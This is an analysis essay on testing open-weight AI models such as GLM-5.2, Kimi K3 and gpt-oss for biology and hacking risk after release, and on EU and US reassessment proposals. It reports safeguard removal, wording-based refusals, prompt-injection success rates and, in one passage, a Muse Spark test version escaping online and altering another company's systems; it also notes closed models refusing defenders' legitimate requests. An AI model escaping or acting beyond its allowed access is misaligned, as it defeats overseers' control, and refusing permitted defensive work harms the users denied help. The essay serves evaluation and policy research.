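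GLM-5.2 did less well on longer tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it solved none of the challenges in a set of long attack scenarios, although it often got through the early stages. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking and found that the models' safeguards did little to hinder it. None of these tests covered biology.

The most thorough public assessment came from the US government. CAISI (2026) finished it on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out, and published it on 17 July. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers. They used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its customers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to check that neither the compression nor their setup had weakened the model.

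For the software and hacking tasks, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a simple agent scaffold with a limited budget. It didn't fine-tune the model or remove its refusals. It used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

An outside tester can also use questions the developer has never seen. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming ability. In CAISI's tests on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5.

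### What CAISI measured in biology

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions and recorded how often the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It didn't test hazardous capability or check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

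Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied compliance by accuracy. CAISI measured compliance for the unmodified model and left accuracy unknown. For an open-weight model, accuracy matters more than compliance because users can remove the refusals. CAISI warns that its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

CAISI's general science scores don't make up for this. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, which is partly biology, but all five models in CAISI's table scored between 90.4% and 95.5%. The same five ranged from 41.7% to 80.1% on PortBench. Because every model does so well on GPQA Diamond, it can't show whether GLM-5.2 is far behind the best closed models in biology or level with them.

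CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 doesn't answer the question either. The estimate comes from a statistical model that gives each AI model *i* a single ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance of success is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

On CAISI's scale, gaining 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved it half the time would then solve it about 91% of the time. The method gives each model a single ability score, so it can't represent a model that is excellent at programming and poor at virology. None of the benchmarks CAISI describes is devoted to biology.

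Still, the comparison is a good reason to test GLM-5.2 properly on biology, since OpenAI presumably treated GPT-5.2 as "High" in that area.

### SaferAI's biology tasks

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in biology and hacking, and it refused none of the tasks. The article gives no biology scores, so it's hard to tell how strong the evidence is.

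It also doesn't specify whether SaferAI used Z.ai's hosted service or a private copy. If SaferAI used the service, any filters Z.ai had in place blocked none of the tasks. If it used a private copy, the test didn't involve Z.ai's filters, but the setup was closer to what an attacker would have.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated an openly malicious purpose, but never refused to develop exploits when no such purpose was stated. The model's refusals seem to depend more on a request's wording than on the work involved. This may be true in biology as well, and may explain why SaferAI's result appears to conflict with the refusals CAISI found.

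Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it. CAISI avoided much of this problem because it had access to versions of the closed models with their outer filters switched off. Testers without that access can measure an open model more fully than the closed model they want to compare it with.

### The interval before the weights come out

Z.ai and Moonshot both let some people use their new models before publishing the weights.

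| Model | Who had access first | From | Weights published | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service | 13 June 2026 | 16 June | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | Users of Moonshot's hosted model | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners | August | Two weeks later | 2 weeks |

Outsiders can test the model during this interval, while the developer can still postpone or cancel the release. However, they usually can't fine-tune a hosted model freely or remove its refusals, so they can find out what people can do with it through prompts and perhaps tools, but not what it could do after further training.

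The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, assessed Kimi K3 between its launch and the release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights. It covered only hacking, and only a selection of tests, because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

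K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the simulated 32-step network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, though, so a real attack would be harder.

Eleven days would have been enough for at least a basic biology test, since SecureBio had only about a week to test GPT-5.5. The testers could not have run a laboratory trial with novices in that time, or done extensive fine-tuning without the weights. Moonshot's hosting setup may also have ruled out biology tests, or the two governments may have considered hacking more urgent.

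The assessment doesn't seem to have changed Moonshot's plans. The company had promised the weights by 27 July, and *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that it published them that day. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, so holding the model in memory takes at least 20 processors with 80 GB each. Anyone can legally test K3's weights, but few university laboratories could afford to run the model, let alone fine-tune it.

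According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks. During this time, it tested and strengthened its controls and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai released the weights after the two weeks.

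Neither account mentions biology. The delay was meant to address hacking, and security companies are sensible testers for that. With two weeks' notice, they may also be able to fix flaws the model finds. A hospital or vaccine maker could probably fix little in that time, so delaying the release of a biologically capable model would be useful mainly if a bad test result could stop it.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one hacking benchmark. In outside testing after the release, Barry combined several benchmarks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models. This result also covers only hacking.

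In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) points out that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. Their developers therefore decide whether outsiders can test a model before release, and for how long.

### RAND's tests of open-weight models

RAND has done some of the outside work that focuses on biology. In an interview published by RAND, Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, describes a recent study of "a few" open-weight models. She reports that the models had capabilities comparable to frontier models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. She doesn't name the models or say how long they had been public, so it's unclear whether the study tested new releases or older ones.

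Guerra cautions that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. She thinks it is very hard to test how much a model would help with the whole process, so researchers rely on what she calls "snapshots" of parts of it.

The RAND study by Lee and colleagues is another such snapshot. It tested unmodified models with biological software. Guerra's team removed safeguards, but she mentions no added software or training in new biology. A capable attacker could remove safeguards, add biological software and train in new biology, all with the same model.

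Developers' own testing gives outside testers little to build on. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards the paper proposes for testing such models, and most met none.

### Models that have been public for months

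Repeating a test is most informative when something has changed, and closed models can change without notice. SecureBio found this with BioTIER, a set of 542 biology questions that measures whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous requests rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added filters. Refusals by GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell over the same period.

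Downloaded weights don't change in this way, so testers who ask them the same questions under the same conditions should get the same score, apart from chance. But even small differences in setup can change the score. CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on a test of developing exploits, and the joint assessment with UK AISI measured 24% on the same benchmark two weeks later. To learn whether people can now do more with an old model, testers have to add something that wasn't available at release, such as new software, new training data or a better scaffold, and keep the other conditions as similar as possible.

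BioTIER covers 52 open and closed models, including older open-weight models, with some of the 52 dating back to 2022. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous requests. But SecureBio measured only refusals, so a model from 2022 that answers every request may still give useless answers. SecureBio plans to judge the quality of the answers as well.

Developers sometimes test their rivals' published models to compare them with their own. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528 about two months after R1-0528 became public, and Meta compared Muse Glimmer with Kimi K3 only a few weeks after K3's weights came out. A developer that wants its own release to seem unimportant has a reason to get the highest possible scores from rival models. But OpenAI put less work into its rivals' models than into its own, so it didn't find out how much anyone could improve them.

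Academic researchers have gone further with modified models. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, but they only removed refusals and didn't try to add knowledge or tools. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2, which is probably the closest anyone has come to testing whether a biology protection in place at release survives later training. But results for a model of DNA don't carry over to a language model that answers a novice's questions.

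No published study seems to do the same for a general-purpose open-weight model, by taking one that has been public for months, adding the best tools or training data that have appeared since, and comparing its biology scores with those from its release. Even for gpt-oss-120b, whose release-time tests OpenAI described in unusual detail, a published biology retest is hard to find. Governments and companies may have done such tests without publishing them, since a result showing how to make an old model more dangerous would be sensitive.

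GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so they would suit a study of this kind. Asking both models the same biology questions would show how much two months of post-training by a strong developer had added. However, Z.ai aimed much of that work at hacking, so a small gain would be weak evidence about what a company specialising in biology could achieve.

Tests of derivative models have also focused on refusals. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes tests by the Financial Times and the safety group Alice, in which altered models responded to requests involving biological weapons. Hadley's test likewise measured compliance with requests for help with terrorism. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for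 versions with their refusals removed.

Derivatives with their refusals removed are easy to find because their creators advertise the change. A derivative that knows more biology than its parent could be harder to find, since it might have an ordinary name and a short description of its training data, like thousands of other models. Testers would have to identify it before measuring what the extra training added, and there seem to be no published biology tests of such derivatives.

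## Proposals for reassessment after release

The outside tests of 2026 were voluntary. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced AI, points out that developers evaluate one version of a model before release, but that no mechanism exists for evaluating its derivatives before people use them.

To close this gap, someone has to decide when to test again, who should do it, which version to test, and what to do about a bad result when nobody can withdraw the weights. Most proposals deal with only one or two of these questions.

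Many open models also lack a proper first test. Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices, which mostly developed around closed models, fail to account for the risks specific to open ones. Only one of the model families they reviewed fully met the requirements of their alternative, proportional evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes tests under malicious fine-tuning as uncommon. For most open models, a thorough retest would be the first thorough test, so there would be no earlier result to compare it with.

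### When to test again

The easiest trigger to enforce is a date, because anyone can see whether the tester missed it. But a fixed interval can be too long for a model close to the threshold. In the earlier example, enhancements use up a tenfold margin in about 1.4 years. With annual tests, that model would be below the threshold by a factor of two at the first test, then cross it about seven months before the second.

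Testers could avoid this by basing each interval on the remaining margin. In the example, a margin of a factor of two lasts about five months, so the second test should come well before then. Tests would become more frequent as the model approached the threshold, but by then its developer would probably have moved on to newer models and lost interest in paying for tests of the old one.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes developers' safety policies as sets of if-then commitments. If a model's tested capabilities cross a threshold, the developer takes a measure it specified in advance. A retest can show that an old model now crosses the threshold. But Zhang's examples of measures are limiting access to verified users and not releasing the model publicly, and a developer can do neither once anyone can download the weights.

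A new tool could also trigger a retest. RAND's count of more than 1,100 biological tools since 2019 works out at about three a week, so nobody could retest every open model for every tool. Testers could instead try each promising tool with one well-studied model, such as gpt-oss-120b, and test other models only if that model's score rose substantially. They would need to replace this reference model from time to time, because some tools may help only more capable models.

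The release of a much stronger model matters for the same reason, since others can use it as a teacher for distillation. However, Casper (2025) notes in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that near-frontier open models alone arrive every few weeks. A rule that required retesting after each one would soon mean constant testing.

Download counts could trigger tests of popular derivatives, but they would miss a derivative trained by a biology group on unusual data and downloaded by only a few dozen people.

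For many other problems with AI, incidents are a good trigger for reassessment. OpenAI restored its old version of GPT-4o after people saw how the new one behaved. In biology, the first clear incident could be the harm that the test should have helped to prevent. Biological attacks are also so rare that models could become much more dangerous for years without an incident prompting a test. Failed attempts, such as a suspicious order that a DNA seller refused, would be more useful if someone could connect them to a particular model.

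### Which version to test

A retest is useful only if it differs from the original test. Testers can give the original model newer tools and training data to see what has become possible since release, or they can test models that other people have made from it to see what has actually been built.

In the first case, testers also have to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He wants testers to set these before they begin, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial.

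If a model's first test imitated a novice with a week and the retest imitated an expert team with a year, a higher score wouldn't show whether better tools had made the model more dangerous. Testers should therefore keep the attacker the same and update what the attacker can obtain. For example, a million dollars may buy more computing than it did at release, and the retest should reflect that.

The number of derivative models makes reassessment difficult. Casper and colleagues call for infrastructure that can evaluate thousands of models while balancing efficiency and thoroughness. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face already have trouble finding models that break their content rules. Fine-tuning each model to test it would take far more computing power than checking its description or refusals.

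Testing a random sample of derivatives wouldn't help much. If one derivative in 1,000 has gained a dangerous skill in biology, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including a dangerous one. Testers would need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

Testing in two stages would work better. In another invented example, ten of 10,000 derivatives are dangerous, and a quick set of questions flags 80% of these and 2% of the rest. Testers would then examine about 208 models closely, eight of them dangerous. They would miss the other two but avoid almost 9,800 expensive tests. The quick test must be sensitive to new biological skill, so counting refusals would not work.

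Missing information about training data makes it harder to choose what to test. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in a 2026 report, and none came with the data recipe the Open Source Initiative requires to call a model open source. A tester who doesn't know whether the developer filtered out virology papers can't tell whether training the model on them would add anything.

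The safety start-up Gray Swan already tests open and closed models on the same benchmarks. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker launched with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on reporting by TechCrunch. One measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

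The tracker measures how a model behaves as its developer supplied it. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, has in mind companies that want to host an open model and need to know whether it behaves reasonably by default. The tracker's tests showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. But someone planning a biological attack would change the defaults first, so a biology version would have to score modified models. It would also need stricter rules about what to publish.

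### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union has gone furthest in deciding who is responsible for a modified model. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on providers of the most capable ones, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". On 18 July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on who counts as a provider. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

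Under the guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator of such a change is the computing power used to modify the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

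This limit is very high compared with the modifications that have worried biosecurity researchers. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, a third of the original training would be about 183 billion tokens, roughly 600 times as many as they used in their attacks on the models. For gpt-oss-120b, a third is 700,000 processor-hours, or $1.4 million at two dollars an hour, so someone could spend more than a million dollars teaching the model biology without reaching the limit.

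When nobody outside the developer knows how much compute trained the original model, the limit for modifying a systemic-risk model is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reaching that limit would take about 2.3 million processor-hours, slightly more than OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b.

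By the same rough conversion, gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its training compute alone would not put it in the systemic-risk category, although OpenAI thought its biological abilities deserved a dedicated study.

The Commission set the limit high to avoid burdening ordinary fine-tuning. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it, according to the guidelines. But additions to the software around a model, such as a new scaffold or a connection to protein-design software, use no training compute, so they could change what the model can do without moving it closer to the limit.

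The wording about a "significant change" could be read more strictly. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) calls the compute limit an "indicative criterion", so a regulator might argue that a small amount of training with a large effect also counts. A biology start-up can easily calculate how much compute it used, but to find out whether it has significantly changed the model's systemic risk, it would have to run the kind of test that it might otherwise have no duty to run.

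artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that anyone who crosses the limit by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. For other models, the duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the extra training data. If each modifier counts only their own compute, three successive companies could each use 30% of the original amount and none would become a provider, although the final model would have had nearly twice the original training compute.

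According to Orrick, further training by the original developer never creates a new model and is instead part of the same model's lifecycle. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is meant to help developers comply with the Act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, and therefore encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. This advice is reasonable, but following it means relying heavily on the test done at release.

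### Monitoring and review in the United States

In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published the report in 2024 and recommended monitoring such models rather than restricting them. NTIA focused on marginal risk, the risk these models add to what already exists, but warned that similar dangers elsewhere don't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

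NTIA also saw a weakness in waiting for evidence, because most researchers study models that are already public. The evidence for restricting a model's weights might therefore appear only after its release, and NTIA added that restrictions work best before weights are widely available. Monitoring a released model can thus provide a good reason to withhold the next one, though too late to withhold the model being studied.

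Özcan and colleagues report that President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. Government bodies in the United States and Britain have recognised restricting open releases as one of the strongest possible safeguards, according to Zhang, but they have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Without such a procedure, a monitoring programme could collect worrying results for years without anyone being required to act.

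In July 2026, shortly after Kimi K3's release, the White House hinted that it might stop American companies from using Chinese models. The industry reacted quickly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese news report. By the end of the week, 235 companies had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in support of open models. Google and OpenAI signed a day after the others.

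MacCarthy attributes the apparent exclusion of open-weight models from the government's voluntary safety review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. He agrees with them that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but doesn't think this justifies exempting the models from review. His example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a test, a closed version got out onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of a newer version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should spare it the same scrutiny.

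The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. The Microsoft letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", but it also praises open models for allowing rigorous evaluation and asks for public investment in shared evaluation tools. It does not oppose testing itself, and the disagreement is mainly about whether the government should be able to act on the results.

Supporters of the exemption often argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning or distillation. This isn't a very good reply, because the provider of a closed model can detect such an attack through its fine-tuning service and cut off the attacker, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out. A better reply is that the review could test the model without its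 safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The ease of removing safeguards would then be a reason for a more demanding review.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In exchange, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. Evaluators would have months of notice instead of the week or so they often get now. But they would test each model only before its release, unless the agreement also required them to retest models already released.

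| Proposal | What triggers a test | Who tests | Version tested | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule, according to the European Commission | Modification with over a third of the original training compute | The modifier, if the model poses systemic risk | Modified model | Legal duties for the modifier |
| Government review, proposed by MacCarthy | Planned release, with continuing assessment | Developer, under government supervision | Developer's model | Ban on models that fail |
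| Scheduled releases, proposed by the Manhattan Institute | Date of the next open release | Independent evaluators | Developer's model | Publication if it passes |
| Large-scale testing, proposed by Casper and colleagues | New models on hosting sites | Coordinated effort, with no single tester named | Thousands of public models | Removal by hosts, better risk estimates |
| Gray Swan's tracker, according to iAfrica | Gray Swan's choice of models | Gray Swan | Models as supplied | Public pressure on developers |

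Of these proposals, only large-scale testing would regularly examine derivatives whose makers used little computing power. Nobody has a budget for such testing or a legal duty to do it.

### Cost, responsibility and the value of open models

A duty to retest could ruin a small developer. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes how the start-up Arcee AI bet much of its remaining cash on one open-weight model, which it trained in 33 days. Two laboratory trials a year at the price of Active Site's would cost $3.8 million, almost as much as the estimated cost of computing for training gpt-oss-120b. Large companies could afford this, so a uniform duty might leave them as the only developers of open models, even though they are the firms that most need competition.

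A sensible reassessment rule would vary with the risk. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* outlines a three-step framework for deciding whether a required evaluation is proportionate. The framework counts computing, staff effort and disruption as burdens on the developer, and requires, among other things, that the evaluation provide meaningful information. A cheap set of biology questions might be proportionate for most open models. A laboratory trial would make sense only for a few, and a public institute could pay for it, since everyone would benefit from the result.

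It is also unclear who should be responsible for reassessment. The original developer knows the model best, but may not know what others have connected to it, and could go out of business while people are still using the weights. A modifier knows what they added, but may be anonymous and in another country. A hosting site can see both the original and modified models, but it made neither and may have thousands of new uploads to handle. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many stages of modification across several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

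If the law made the original developer responsible for testing every later version, the duty would never end, and developers might respond by not publishing weights. If it made only modifiers responsible, those with the worst intentions would ignore it. It seems more workable to require developers to retest their own popular models for a fixed period and companies that sell modified versions to test those, though this would still leave out private copies.

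Open models have benefits that such duties could easily reduce. The Microsoft letter emphasises lower prices, competition, and customers' control over their own data. According to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, closed, open-weight and fully open-source models complement one another, so a shortage of any type weakens the whole system. Open models can also help defenders. @IT reports that when Hugging Face was attacked, the closed models it asked for help refused because of their guardrails, so the company used Z.ai's open GLM instead.

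Research also depends on access to weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, identifies eight ways in which researchers use AI models. Five require the weights, and two others mostly require them. These uses include continuing a model's pre-training to give it more general knowledge and combining different models. Such changes can make a test done at release out of date, so a rule requiring a new biology test after each one would burden much of the research for which people want open weights.

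These benefits are a good argument against restrictions and expensive duties but a weak one against retesting, because an outside tester can download and examine an old model without taking it away from anyone. Mint reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have broadly supported open models while warning of trade-offs, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei mentioned biological attacks among the possible misuses. Better evidence about old models would help show how large that trade-off is.

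Developers could make such testing easier, at almost no cost, by clearly promising not to sue researchers who test safeguards in good faith. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise these researchers legal protection, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. A clear promise would encourage outsiders to do work that the developers can't afford or would rather not do.

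A reassuring result could also do harm if people trusted it too much. Passing four retests in a row wouldn't prove an upper limit on what a model can do, but it might make people less careful.

### What can follow a bad result

MacCarthy wants governments to ban models that fail retesting. His proposal is one response to critics, who can reasonably ask what use it is to learn that a model has become dangerous when everyone already has it. Most people download weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and a US ban could reach the companies that provide either service. Determined people might still find copies, but he thinks a ban would make the model as unattractive to ordinary users as other illegal goods.

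MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a ban would stop only legitimate American users because the weights spread around the world within minutes. The French developer Mistral has already released a model, Mixtral 8x7b, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, according to NTIA. In response, MacCarthy proposes international cooperation, above all with China. He would require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate.

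A ban would be most effective for very large models. NTIA expects these to depend more on commercial data centres, whose operators can receive legal requests. Kimi K3 is an extreme example. Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 processors, according to Tom's Hardware. If a retest found that K3 had become dangerous, cloud companies could stop offering it or screen biology requests.

Control through data centres would not cover smaller models. On the general index in Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below. The control would therefore cover the most capable models, but only until smaller ones reach the same level in biology. It would also do little to stop someone who wants a biological weapon enough to buy the hardware.

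Developers have more options if they release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues describe releases that begin with a limited group, and technical schemes that keep part of the model on the developer's servers. They examined the documentation of ten widely used model families and found no mention of staged deployment. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some weights might one day be available only to verified users for approved purposes. If a retest during a limited release gave a worrying result, the developer could still cancel the full release, although a leak of the weights would end the limits on access.

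The market may already be creating some of this time. According to the analysis covered by @IT, the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has tended to grow, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than for safety review. Evaluators could use the delay whatever the reason for it.

A retest can also improve the decision about the next model. If a developer predicted at release that others would raise its model's biology score by at most 5 points within a year, and a retest finds a rise of 12, the developer should allow a wider margin for the successor. The release-time test depends on forecasts of this kind, and developers have almost no published results to check them against. Retesting a few well-documented models therefore seems worthwhile, even if nobody could do anything about the weights already released.

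Defences outside AI can be improved without recalling a model. If an old open model with new tools succeeded at ABC-Bench's task of getting DNA fragments past sellers' screening, testers could tell the sellers privately which orders they had missed. The sellers could then fix their screening, which would also protect them against other models with the same ability. If Greenblatt is right about how much risk better screening could remove, this might be the most valuable response.

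Public-health agencies would need earlier warning. If a series of retests showed open models steadily improving at troubleshooting virology experiments, the results could support the case for spending on disease surveillance before any model crossed a threshold. They would be less useful for predicting a particular attack.

Tracing methods could help investigators after an attack. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access may undermine safety, describes watermarks and provenance records as ways to trace a model's output to its source, but not to prevent misuse.

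Testers also have to be careful about how they share a bad result. A report that a named model becomes dangerous with a named tool would help screening companies, but also help an attacker choose what to download. Testers could give the details to the developer, hosting sites, DNA sellers and health agencies, and publish only the change in score and the effort it took. The result would then be harder for other researchers to check, which is a loss in a field with so few independent tests.
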